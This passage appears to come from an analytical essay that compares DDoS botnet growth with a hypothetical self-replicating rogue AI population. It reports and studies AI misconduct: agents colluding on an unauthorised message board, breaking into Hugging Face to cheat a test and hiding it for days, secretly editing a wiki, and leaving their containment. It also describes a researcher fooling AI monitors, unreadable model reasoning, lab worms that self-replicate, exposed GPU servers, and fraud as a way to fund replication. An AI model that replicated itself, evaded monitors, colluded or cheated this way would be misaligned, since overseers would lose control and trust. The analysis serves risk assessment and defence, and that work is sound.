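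The larger factor for device numbers reflects the new ways operators found to infect devices. For example, Kimwolf reached TV boxes through residential proxy services, and Aisuru reportedly used undisclosed flaws.

The factor of 1.4 for better-connected machines is based on a guess that cloud servers and similar hosts supplied about 30% of the traffic. If that guess is right, the remaining threefold rise in traffic per device came from faster internet lines and better hardware.

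Together, the two passive causes account for an estimated 4.5-fold increase over nine years, or about 18% a year. The operators' factors account for a further 6.3-fold increase. Passive growth was therefore much slower than growth in the records, which rose 44% a year from the same starting point.

The range around this estimate is very wide. If four million bots took part in the record flood, each sent about as much as a camera did in 2016, and if the pool of devices that scanning could reach did not grow, the passive factor is 1. If only 500,000 took part, each sent 63 Mbps, eight times as much as in 2016. If the pool also doubled and none of the extra speed came from operators choosing better machines, the passive factor would be about 16, or 35% a year.

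Kimwolf makes the division debatable even if the counts are right. The table lists the growth from TV boxes under the operators' effort because they found the way in. But the same method would have reached fewer boxes in 2016, because manufacturers had sold fewer. If the number of exposed boxes has doubled since then, a factor of 2 belongs to passive growth, and the split becomes 9 for passive growth to 3.2 for the operators. The right adjustment is unknown without a count of exposed boxes for both years.

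The timing is clearer evidence of the operators' role. Fibre connections and TV boxes were added gradually, so they can't explain why the record stayed flat for years and then rose eightfold. They probably explain part of how high it eventually went, though, because the operators of 2025 were exploiting devices and connections that had accumulated while the record was flat.

### Compared with internet traffic

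A flood of 31.4 Tbps matters less if the internet has grown by the same proportion. Traffic at Arelion, which runs one of the largest international backbones (long-distance networks that connect internet providers), gives a rough idea of that growth. According to Arelion's *A connectivity milestone*, its traffic took 30 years to reach 100 Tbps, in 2023, and another two and a half years to reach 200 Tbps, a doubling that equals growth of about 32% a year.

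The record flood equaled about 3.5% of Arelion's traffic in 2023 and about 16% at the later date, so floods grew much faster than traffic over this short period. The comparison is less clear over a longer period. If traffic had grown at 32% a year since 2016, it would have risen about 13-fold by November 2025. The record rose 50-fold from the Krebs attack and 29-fold from the OVH attack, so it became two to four times as large relative to traffic. Measured from the 2.54 Tbps attack on Google in 2017, it became only 1.3 times as large.

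Extending Arelion's recent rate back to 2016 is a guess, but the security researcher Geer (2015) estimated that the network was growing at a similar rate, 35% a year. At that rate, the record attack is still about two to three times as large relative to traffic as it was in 2016.

From September 2017 to autumn 2024 the record attack size rose 1.5-fold, while traffic growing at 32% a year would have risen sevenfold. The largest known floods must therefore have been weaker relative to traffic in mid-2024 than in 2017. If traffic kept growing at that rate, they did not exceed their 2017 strength relative to traffic until the 29.7 Tbps attack in October 2025.

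### Compared with defenders' capacity

The networks that absorb floods have also grown. Converge Digest's *Cloudflare expands to 250 cities and reaches 100 Tbps capacity* (2021) reports that Cloudflare's capacity had more than tripled in two years to 100 Tbps, so it was below about 33 Tbps in 2019.

| Date | Cloudflare's capacity | Largest known flood | Capacity divided by flood |
|---|---|---|---|
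| September 2019 | below 33 Tbps | 2.5 Tbps | below 13 |
| September 2021 | 100 Tbps | 2.5 Tbps | 39 |
| Late 2025 | 321 Tbps | 29.7 Tbps | 11 |
| April 2026 | 500 Tbps | 31.4 Tbps | 16 |

The safety margin tripled, shrank to its old level and partly recovered. Cloudflare's capacity grew about 42% a year between 2021 and 2026, close to the records' long-term growth rate. Other companies expanded too. Bergman's *100 Tbps capacity* reports that Fastly, which delivers websites for other companies, grew from 40 Gbps in 2011 to 100 Tbps nearly nine years later, although a young company can grow quickly because it starts small.

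Cloudflare's *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026) defines the 500 Tbps as the combined capacity of all ports that connect the company to other networks, in more than 330 cities. Normal traffic uses a fraction of this, and Cloudflare calls the rest its DDoS budget. But bot traffic mostly arrives at data centres near its source, so a flood from one region, such as Brazil, could fill the ports there while hundreds of terabits per second stayed free elsewhere. The 29.7 Tbps flood was spread widely enough that data centres in 113 countries absorbed it.

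Cloudflare's systems blocked the 31.4 Tbps flood without alerting an engineer. The company thinks that a decade earlier only a national government could have gathered the resources to withstand an attack of that size.

### Dividing by the size of the internet

*Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (Jardine, 2015) makes the general case for measuring attacks relative to the size of the internet. Security companies usually publish totals, such as the number of attacks in a year, or changes from the year before. Jardine compares this to judging a city only by its number of crimes. A town of 1,000 people with 100 violent crimes is more dangerous than a city of 100,000 with 1,000.

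Jardine uses figures from the security company Symantec to show that the number of botnet-infected computers fell 80%, from 9.4 million in 2008 to 1.9 million in 2014. The number per million internet users fell 89%, from 6,042 to 650. Jardine warns that the data come from private companies and may not represent the whole internet.

The record flood, however, grew tenfold in the same six years, from 40 to 400 Gbps. Internet traffic rose about sixfold, by estimates that Jardine also uses, so the largest flood grew relative to traffic while bots per user fell sharply. Much of the difference came from reflection, which needs few bots.

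Dividing the number of bots by the number of internet users measures how likely a computer owner's machine is to become a bot. Jardine acknowledges in a footnote that this is different from the risk that a botnet will attack a website. A botnet can send its whole flood to one target, and a billion more internet users do not make that flood any smaller. For a victim, the size of the attack should be divided by the capacity of the victim's own connection, or that of whoever protects it.

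Geer agreed with Jardine that raw counts mislead, but objected that averages hide rare extreme events. When a few events are much larger than the rest, most days can get better while the worst days get worse. Floods fit this description. Of the 18.2 million network-level attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026, about one in 73,000 (251) exceeded 1 Tbps, so an average would barely reflect them.

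Geer also doubted that anyone knows the correct denominator, which should be everything that could have gone wrong. In September 2001 the Nimda worm opened a back door on the computers it infected, while an older virus that made modems repeatedly dial the US emergency number was still available online. Nobody combined the two, but the combination could have shut down emergency lines across the country, and no statistic from before that month would have included that possibility. The Kimwolf operators' route through proxy services was a similar surprise, because counts of internet-exposed devices left out those TV boxes.

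The number of attacks is also uncertain, and the data compared by Hiesgen and colleagues can't reliably show whether it grew faster than the internet. They criticise industry reports for failing to set attacks against overall traffic, but their own comparison of attack counts does not correct for growth in traffic, customers or coverage either. Five of the 24 reports described direct attacks as increasing and none as decreasing, while for reflection attacks two reported a rise and three a fall. Of the 28.5 million targets seen by four academic observation systems over four and a half years, only 0.55% were seen by all four.

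### Victims without protection

A network with hundreds of terabits per second of capacity protects only the targets behind it. Cloudflare says it protects more than 20% of the web, and it offers basic protection for free, so cost is not the only obstacle to getting protection. But many targets are not websites, or run their own networks. Providers can also withdraw protection. Famera and colleagues report that Akamai dropped Krebs's site because of the cost of the attack, and that the site was then offline for four days. Hiesgen and colleagues note that relying on a few very large networks also strengthens the market power of the companies that own them.

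For a small organisation the record attack size hardly matters, because the 1.1 Tbps of 2016 was already far more than enough to take it offline. Cloudflare's *Network-layer DDoS attack trends for Q3 2020* explains that many organisations' connections carry far less than 1 Gbps. Attackers seem to know this, since 87% of attacks stayed below 1 Gbps in that quarter and 98% did in the third quarter of 2026. The typical attack has not grown, although Cloudflare blocked about three times as many network-level attacks in that quarter as a year before, perhaps partly because it had more customers.

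Faster bots make these ordinary attacks easier to launch. Filling a 1 Gbps connection took about 130 bots at the average rate per bot in the OVH attack, but takes about 32 at the average rate in the Azure attack. An operator can therefore use fewer devices for each attack, or serve more customers at once from the same botnet. One hundredth of the devices that attacked Azure could send 157 Gbps, compared with about 11 Gbps for the same fraction of those that attacked OVH. Cloudflare estimates that 100 Gbps is enough to knock most unprotected data centres offline.

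## What a rogue AI population would run on

A cheap camera can join a botnet because sending junk traffic takes little computing power. Running a capable AI model takes far more, so a rogue AI population could run on only a small fraction of the machines that botnets use. Much of what it would need already exists. Anyone can download the weights of good models, companies have bought millions of suitable processors, and in laboratory tests AI agents have broken into other machines and copied themselves onto them. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a rogue AI population that sustains itself.

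### The threat model

The best-known version of the scenario comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Its 2023 paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* describes AI agents that make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power. They use that power to run more copies of themselves, run faster, improve their own software and possibly train more capable successors. After years of this, there could be thousands or millions of copies.

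In this scenario an AI system doesn't have to escape from its developer, because its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, may already be available. Criminals may also adapt a model for the purpose.

METR returned to the subject in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which predates all the replication experiments described below. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR, argues that once AI systems can replicate reliably, shutting down servers will no longer stop them, because copies can spread across the world's computers and hide. The botnets Hajime and Mozi, which ran for years without active operators, lend this some support. But they infected cameras and routers that nobody looked after, and whoever pays for an expensive AI processor is more likely to notice unknown work running on it.

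OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar threat models. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), their main elements are acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement. Black, Stickland and colleagues turned the idea into RepliBench, a test with 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying them onto other computers, and staying there for a long time. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat, but the models completed many individual steps and were improving quickly.

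These requirements have rough equivalents in a botnet:

| Requirement | Equivalent in a botnet | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the malware | open-weight models, theft from a developer |
| Suitable hardware | cameras, routers, TV boxes | rented, bought or hijacked computers |
| Money or stolen access | rental fees, factory passwords | paid work, fraud, break-ins |
| Places to hide | homes whose owners notice nothing | neglected servers, home networks, small hosting companies |

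### Weights that anyone can download

A rogue AI population could run on an open-weight model without stealing the weights, and the developer cannot withdraw the model after publishing it. But the strongest models are available only through the companies that built them, so a population restricted to open-weight models would be less capable, to a degree that depends on the task.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a vulnerable computer to break into and asked them to set up a working copy of a model there. The closed models they tested copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than their own.

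| Model controlling the agent | Availability | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | closed | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 6–19% |
| Opus 4 (previous generation) | closed | 6% |
| GPT-5 (previous generation) | closed | 0% |

In May 2026 a small open-weight model did as well as one leading closed model and much better than the previous generation of closed models, though it was still far behind Opus 4.6. The smaller Qwen model also beat the larger one, so size is a poor guide to ability on this task. The results are weak evidence of other abilities that a rogue population would need, such as earning money or avoiding detection for months.

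### Hardware that can run them

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has to hold the model's weights in its memory, and the amount it needs is easy to estimate:

*memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8*

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Developers usually publish them with 16 bits each, but people who run models at home often compress them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter and makes the model slightly less accurate.

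| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | an ordinary gaming computer |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | a gaming card with 24 GB |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | one data-centre GPU with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | seven data-centre GPUs |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A good gaming computer could still hold the compressed version of a model as large as Qwen3.6-27B. Air and colleagues ran their model on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. A camera or router has far too little memory for either model.

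The number of suitable data-centre GPUs is known only roughly. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used the A100 and a newer Nvidia card, and said both belong to classes of GPU that have shipped in the millions over the past four years. Cloud providers, research institutions and companies own many of them. As with cameras, the share with weak security matters more than the total, but that share is unknown. If attackers could take over 1% of a million such GPUs, they would have 10,000.

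### 175,000 exposed computers

The closest match to the insecure camera is a computer that runs an open-weight model and answers requests from anyone on the internet. Many people run such models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting can expose it to the whole internet.

Researchers at the security company SentinelOne and at Censys scanned the internet for these computers over 293 days and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*, January 2026). A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

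Far fewer were online at any one time. The scans recorded 7.23 million sightings, but 36% of the computers appeared only once. Some of these may have been machines already counted under another address, a problem that also inflated early counts of Mirai. About 23,000 computers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings. Within this group, SentinelLABS identified 5,000 with strong capabilities and an average uptime of 87%, so about 4,350 of them would be online at a typical moment, less than a hundredth of Mirai's peak population.

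Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the computers, and models of 1 to 7 billion were nearly as common. Of the compression formats the scans recorded, 72% used 4 bits. The typical model therefore takes about 4 to 7 GB, a third to a half of what Qwen3.6-27B needs at the same compression.

A rogue AI population could send requests to the models already installed on these computers. This requires no break-in and costs nothing, but most of those models are too weak for difficult work. It could also take over the computers and install a better model on those with enough memory. The survey recorded which models the owners had chosen, not the largest ones their hardware could run, so the number of computers that could run a better model is unknown.

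Some of the exposed computers could also be a way into other systems. Nearly half offered tool calling, which lets a model run programs or query other services. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when anyone can connect to the computer without a password.

One advantage for defenders is that the owners of the exposed computers installed the software themselves and can close the opening by changing the setting back, whereas the owner of a hijacked camera may not know that it has a password. In 2014, professionally managed time servers were repaired much faster than home devices. But 56% of the exposed computers were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which include home connections, so many may have no professional administrator.

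### Money and stolen access

A population that rents its hardware has to earn more than it spends. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent could receive payments in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls and pay for computing, storage and transaction fees from the same wallet. If a GPU rents for an assumed $2 an hour, a copy that uses it all day has to earn $48 a day to cover the rent.

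Fraud could pay for many copies of a rogue AI. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines business email fraud, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers and ask employees to transfer money. The network equipment maker Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million to such fraud in 2015, and total losses were $2.9 billion in 2023. If AI agents captured 1% of the 2023 total, or $29 million, they could rent about 1,650 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each.

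This only illustrates the scale. Human criminals already compete for that money, banks recover some of it, and the agents would have to convert the rest into a form of payment that hosting companies accept. The simulation in *Small models, big threats* also starts after an attacker has gained access to the company's email accounts, and gaining that access may be the harder part.

Stolen access avoids these costs because the victim pays for the hardware and electricity, but it depends on security mistakes like those that made Mirai possible. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its factory passwords. A human attacker was using the AI system, but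 a rogue population would face the same obstacle.

### An AI-driven worm in the laboratory

Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, tested whether an AI model could spread on stolen hardware. They built a worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. An ordinary open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, decided how to attack each machine. The researchers withheld many technical details to avoid helping criminals.

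Earlier worms exploited a fixed list of flaws, so patching those flaws was enough to stop them. This one could look for a different weakness on each machine, and it exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their requests to the model on a machine that had one, so even small devices could help the worm spread.

In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained full control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. Most attempts to break in failed, but other copies tried again until one succeeded.

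The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas Mirai at first doubled every 75 minutes. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The slower spread gives defenders more time, although Guan and colleagues expect the worm to speed up as hardware and models improve.

The conditions also favoured the worm. The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine, installed no defensive software and let all the machines communicate with one another. Real networks have well-secured machines too, and finding the weak ones takes time.

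The main runs also did not test whether the worm could run entirely on captured hardware, because a shared pool of GPUs handled all the model's requests. In a separate test with real GPUs on the target machines, the worm installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm can therefore set up its model on captured machines, but nobody has shown a whole population running that way for a week.

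Guan and colleagues call the threat self-sustaining because the worm can obtain its own computing power. A botnet must also replace cleaned devices to sustain itself. Nobody cleaned any machines in the experiment, so it could not show whether the worm would replace its losses.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the results as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, since the researchers deliberately gave it no means of concealment. Dividing networks into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing patches would still interrupt its spread. But a worm that had already spread widely might keep running after defenders removed the original attacker or server.

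### Places to hide

A shutdown could be difficult on the exposed computers outside AI companies. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of them, depending on the classification. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's server, but nobody has the same power over a computer in someone's home. Security teams that find such a machine may lack the legal authority to act, as police did with the devices left over from botnet takedowns.

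AI companies have much more control over their own hardware, and METR has studied how well a group of agents could hide there. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the possibility of a rogue deployment, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

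According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models generally have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, so METR concludes that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher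 did.

That conclusion depends on people being able to read the reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told US senators in September 2026 that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form humans could not fully understand. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable solution.

These findings concern hardware owned by the company under investigation. If a rogue AI population ran on rented and hijacked machines, no single owner could inspect or disconnect them all, but the population would lose access to the large clusters that run the strongest models.

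### Incidents outside the laboratory

In the most serious known incident, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking abilities. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the same Senate hearing that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the break-in.

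The break-in was part of a larger effort to cheat on the test, and the agents spent days trying to conceal it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and an unauthorised message board. Large numbers of agents can therefore cooperate against their developer's wishes. But OpenAI started these agents, and they did not pay for or capture the hardware they ran on.

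Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (September 2026) that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a public programming wiki in May and June, apparently to coordinate with one another, and that nobody noticed until late August.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents left the restricted environments meant to contain them. The article objects to calling the agents rogue because the word attributes human motives to software and distracts from other problems.

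None of these incidents is known to have produced agents that obtained their own hardware, replaced lost copies and kept running outside human control. METR also knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. When agents had broken rules, it was usually to complete a difficult task or to appear to have completed it.

Senator Andy Kim warned at the hearing that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public. Small populations would be especially easy to miss, since a few copies on rented servers could look like ordinary customers. A large population would need thousands of GPUs, which would give their owners or the companies renting them out more chances to notice.

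## Whether a suppressed rogue AI population would gain capacity by itself

Suppose that a rogue AI population established itself, and that defenders kept it small but never eliminated it, as they have done with botnets. It might still become more capable every year. The argument has four steps:

1. Defenders keep removing copies and the population keeps replacing them, so it runs on a roughly constant number of machines.
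2. Chip makers sell faster processors, which gradually replace the older machines that the population runs on.
3. Developers publish better open-weight models, and the copies switch to them.
4. Each machine therefore does more work every year, and total capacity rises even though the population has gained no ground against the defenders.

As with botnets, capacity is a product:

*capacity = machines × work per machine*

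*work per machine = computing power per machine × work per unit of computing power*

Faster chips raise the computing power per machine. Better models raise the work that the same computing power produces.

The full argument is inferred from several sources, each of which covers only part of it. Guan and colleagues come closest. They attribute most of their experimental worm's failures to the limits of a small 2025 model, and expect these limits to shrink as models get better at writing code. *The next ecology*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to cost. Running a leading model takes roughly a million dollars' worth of GPUs, which is too much for a rogue AI, but the post argues that the best open-weight models are capable enough to be a threat once they become affordable to run. It predicts self-replicating AI by the end of 2027.

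### A worked example

The starting numbers in this example are invented, but the growth rates come from published estimates. A rogue AI population runs on 10,000 GPUs, and defenders hold it at that number for three years. The world's AI chips are initially equivalent to 20 million of these GPUs.

Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that better chip technology multiplies computing capacity by 1.4 a year. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a fixed level of performance on AI tests falls five- to tenfold a year, and more efficient models and software account for about a threefold gain. Together, the chip and software gains make each machine about 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times as productive every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since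 2022.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Work per machine | 1 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 74 |
| Population's capacity | 10,000 | 42,000 | 176,000 | 741,000 |
| World's AI computing power, in starting GPUs | 20 million | 66 million | 218 million | 719 million |
| Population's share of that computing power | 0.05% | 0.021% | 0.009% | 0.004% |

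The population's capacity rises 74-fold while its share of the world's computing power falls 13-fold. The share depends only on hardware, because everyone else can use more efficient models too. To keep its share, the population would have to increase its number of machines 2.4-fold every year.

Most of the growth comes from better models. If the copies never switched to newer ones, capacity would rise only 2.7-fold in three years. The larger figure also assumes that efficiency improves as fast on the population's own tasks as on standard tests, but nobody has shown this for break-ins or fraud.

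### Which harms depend on capacity, and which on share

Absolute capacity matters for harms that take a fixed amount of work. For example, writing to a pensioner while posing as a bank doesn't get harder when technology companies buy more GPUs. If one fraud attempt took a full day on a GPU of the kind the population started with, the population could make 10,000 attempts a day at the start and 741,000 a day after three years.

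The population's capacity also depends on the best model its copies can run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models were an average of four months behind the strongest closed ones. If that gap persists, a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model could reach the population within months, even if the population has only a small share of computing power.

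The population's share of total computing power matters when it competes with others, for example to earn money in a market, bid for GPUs, or find software flaws before defenders do. In the worked example, its raw computing power grows 2.7-fold while everyone's combined computing power grows 36-fold. It would therefore probably be in a worse position to overpower the AI companies or a government after three years than at the start.

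Many harms fall between these cases because some victims have good defences and others have none. Cloudflare's network has grown about as fast as the largest floods, so the websites behind it are roughly as safe as before, but unprotected companies have become easier to knock offline. A rogue AI population could have a similar effect. A bank with the newest AI defences would be protected as long as the population's share stayed small, but a clinic with an old server would face the full rise in the population's capacity.

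### Comparing the argument with the botnet record

The botnet record gives some support to the idea that a suppressed population holds a constant number of machines, since the largest scanning botnets of 2016, 2017 and 2025 each held roughly 500,000 to 700,000 devices. But Conficker shrank while more PCs came into use, and Kimwolf grew far larger than Mirai because its operators found a way past home routers. The number stayed steady only while neither attackers nor defenders found a better method.

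Griffioen and Doerr found that most Mirai variants also needed constant upkeep from their operators' servers. A rogue AI population would have to do this work itself. If each copy produced fewer than one replacement on average before defenders removed it, the population would disappear no matter how much the hardware improved.

The epidemic model used for Mirai shows how better technology could change the number of machines. In that model, an infection settles at

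*infected machines = N × (1 − 1/R₀)*

where *N* is again the number of vulnerable machines and *R₀* the basic reproduction number. If *R₀* rises from 1.1 to 1.3, the infected share rises from 9% to 23%. A better model could raise *R₀* by making break-ins succeed more often. It could also raise *N*, because more computers would be able to run a capable model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the delay may be longer in everyday use. Applying this model to rogue AI is an inference, and nobody has measured *R₀* for such a population.

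Faster home connections, which botnet operators did nothing to bring about, are the closest botnet equivalent to faster chips. Microsoft (2025), describing the 15.72 Tbps attack on Azure, wrote that "attackers are scaling with the internet itself" as fibre spreads and devices become more powerful.

When a household gets fibre, its infected camera stays infected and can send more traffic. A rogue AI population doesn't gain capacity this way, because the GPUs it runs on don't get faster. When an owner buys a new GPU, the population must rent or break into the new machine to use it.

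The botnet gains were also much slower. At the estimated 18% a year for all passive growth, capacity doubles in a little over four years, compared with about six months in the worked example. The botnet record suggests that passive growth is possible but does not support a rate as fast as the example's.

Better models have no close equivalent in the botnet record. The publication of Mirai's source code is a partial comparison, because it let anyone use a better program without having to write it, but the operators ended up fighting over the same devices. Open-weight models are also available to everyone, including criminals and other rogue populations looking for the same poorly secured GPUs. One population might gain little from a better model if its rivals got it on the same day.

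The final step, a rise in total capacity without any new success against defenders, fits the records of 2025 poorly. The record rose steeply after seven nearly flat years, and home connections can't have changed much in the four weeks in which Cloudflare estimates Aisuru doubled. The operators had found new flaws and new routes into devices.

But the devices and fast connections they exploited had accumulated during the quiet years. A rogue AI population's visible activity might likewise stay level for years while more computers became able to run good models, and one new way of breaking in could then make all of those computers available to it at once.

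### Competition for computing power

A rogue copy that rents a GPU competes with everyone else who wants it. Patel argues that the price will rise as models improve, because the same chip will earn its user more money. If an H100, a common data-centre GPU, could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the mid-2026 price. Less valuable uses of AI would then no longer be worth the cost.

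When Patel wrote this, prices had already risen by more than 40% since February. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that models process grows about tenfold. Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are.

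Renting 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour costs about $175 million a year. At $20 an hour, the same money rents 1,000. A tenfold price rise would therefore cancel a little more than a year and a half of the growth in the worked example.

A rogue copy would earn more as GPUs became more valuable if its model were as good as everyone else's. But a population limited to open-weight models would earn less than better models while paying GPU prices those models had driven up.

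Rogue AIs wouldn't have to pay rent for machines they stole, but as GPUs became more valuable, their owners would have more reason to guard them. Human criminals would also want these machines, and competition among attackers could limit how many any one attacker holds, as with cameras after 2016.

Computing power may also become concentrated where it is harder to steal. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the largest companies keep growing faster than the rest, a shrinking share of GPUs will belong to the smaller companies and universities where a rogue population could hide more easily.

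A shortage of computing power might not stop the population from gaining capacity. Epoch AI expects small models to match today's leading models quickly, so copies on cheap hardware could keep improving even if the best GPUs became unaffordable. Patel concedes that people have often predicted shortages that never came, and expects computing power to become cheap again once robots can build chips and data centres.

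### Earning money with a weaker model

A model that translated business letters well could have earned good money in 2020. Today it would earn almost nothing, because anyone can run a model that does this. A rogue population that funds itself by selling its work would continually face this problem, since its customers could buy the same work from a better model.

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay on AI agents that pay for their own computing, treats running costs as the only limit on replication inherent in the technology. Such agents could do freelance work online, but the essay expects competition to push their pay down to subsistence level and many of them to turn to crime, which pays better. How many could survive is "deeply unclear", and some might obey the law, so not all of them would count as rogue.

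Subsistence pay would change the capacity calculation. If a copy needs $48 a day for its GPU and earns exactly that by working all day, it has no time left to do anything else. The useful quantity is what remains after upkeep:

*free capacity = total capacity − work spent on staying alive*

A camera in a botnet needs very little upkeep, because it can scan for new victims with spare processing power and still join an attack at full strength. An AI population might use most of its capacity to earn rent or replace lost machines, so its total capacity could rise steeply without much increase in the harm it could do. This is an inference, and the size of the effect depends on how much money the copies can earn.

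The pressure on wages only partly applies to fraud and theft, because criminals' takings depend on how well victims protect themselves, and many victims will not have the latest defences. But other criminals with stronger models may compete for the same victims. The objection is therefore strongest against a population that rents its hardware and does honest work, and much weaker against one that steals both hardware and money.

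Governments could also make renting harder. *On the Loose* proposes identifiers for AI agents, so that companies could freeze the assets of criminal ones and refuse to do business with them. The essay opposes a complete ban on self-supporting agents because a ban would push the law-abiding ones into crime. No such identifier system exists, and it would do nothing about stolen machines.

### Defenders with better AI

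Defenders can use better models too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) lists early examples of AI finding software flaws. The AI company XBOW reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 flaws in a few months. In a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven teams found 54 new flaws with four hours of computing. Attackers can use the same skill, but they can't exploit a flaw that the software maker finds and fixes first.

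Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations automate patch testing and use AI to search their own networks for weaknesses. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may also need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Hajime, the botnet that shut Mirai out of devices, was a primitive version of this.

Holding the number of machines constant already assumes that defenders improve. Suppose the population in the worked example spends a tenth of its work on breaking into new machines, and at the start this exactly replaces the machines defenders remove. A year later the same tenth represents 4.2 times as much work. If the defences had not changed, the population would be gaining machines faster than it lost them. Defenders would have to become about four times as effective each year to keep the number level.

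Defenders might manage more than that, since they have far more computing power than the rogue AI population. Microsoft's automatic updates show how effective a defender can be with access to most of the vulnerable machines. But a defender who finds a flaw must get the fix onto every affected machine, and attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. When Guan and colleagues gave their worm the published advisories for newly disclosed flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

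The balance between AI attackers and AI defenders is probably the most important unknown in this argument. The botnet record can't settle it, because humans did most of the attacking and defending.

### Better-protected machines

Owners of expensive GPUs may secure them better than people secure cameras. In the worked example, defenders could hold capacity level by cutting the number of machines by 76% a year, after counting replacements. At Conficker's median decline of 37% a year, capacity would still grow 2.6-fold annually. A clean-up as fast as that of time servers in 2014 would reduce capacity.

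Professional administrators managed many of those time servers, as they do most data-centre GPUs. Guan and colleagues also recommend making machines prove their identity for every request, even inside a company's own network, so that one captured machine doesn't give access to the rest.

As smaller models improve, however, more of the computers that can run a rogue AI may be home machines, which nobody manages professionally. The clean-up of open DNS servers, many of them home routers, barely progressed in a year. Better protection in data centres might therefore push a rogue population into homes, where each machine is weaker but stays compromised for longer.

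Defenders also respond to damage, so more work per machine would attract more attention. They might tolerate 10,000 copies sending spam but not the same number breaking into hospitals. A rogue population might therefore hold back, as Rapper Bot's operators allegedly did, and leave some of its growing capacity unused. If defenders removed the most conspicuous copies first, the remaining copies would be those best at hiding, and the population would be harder to count.

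### An AI that does the operator's work

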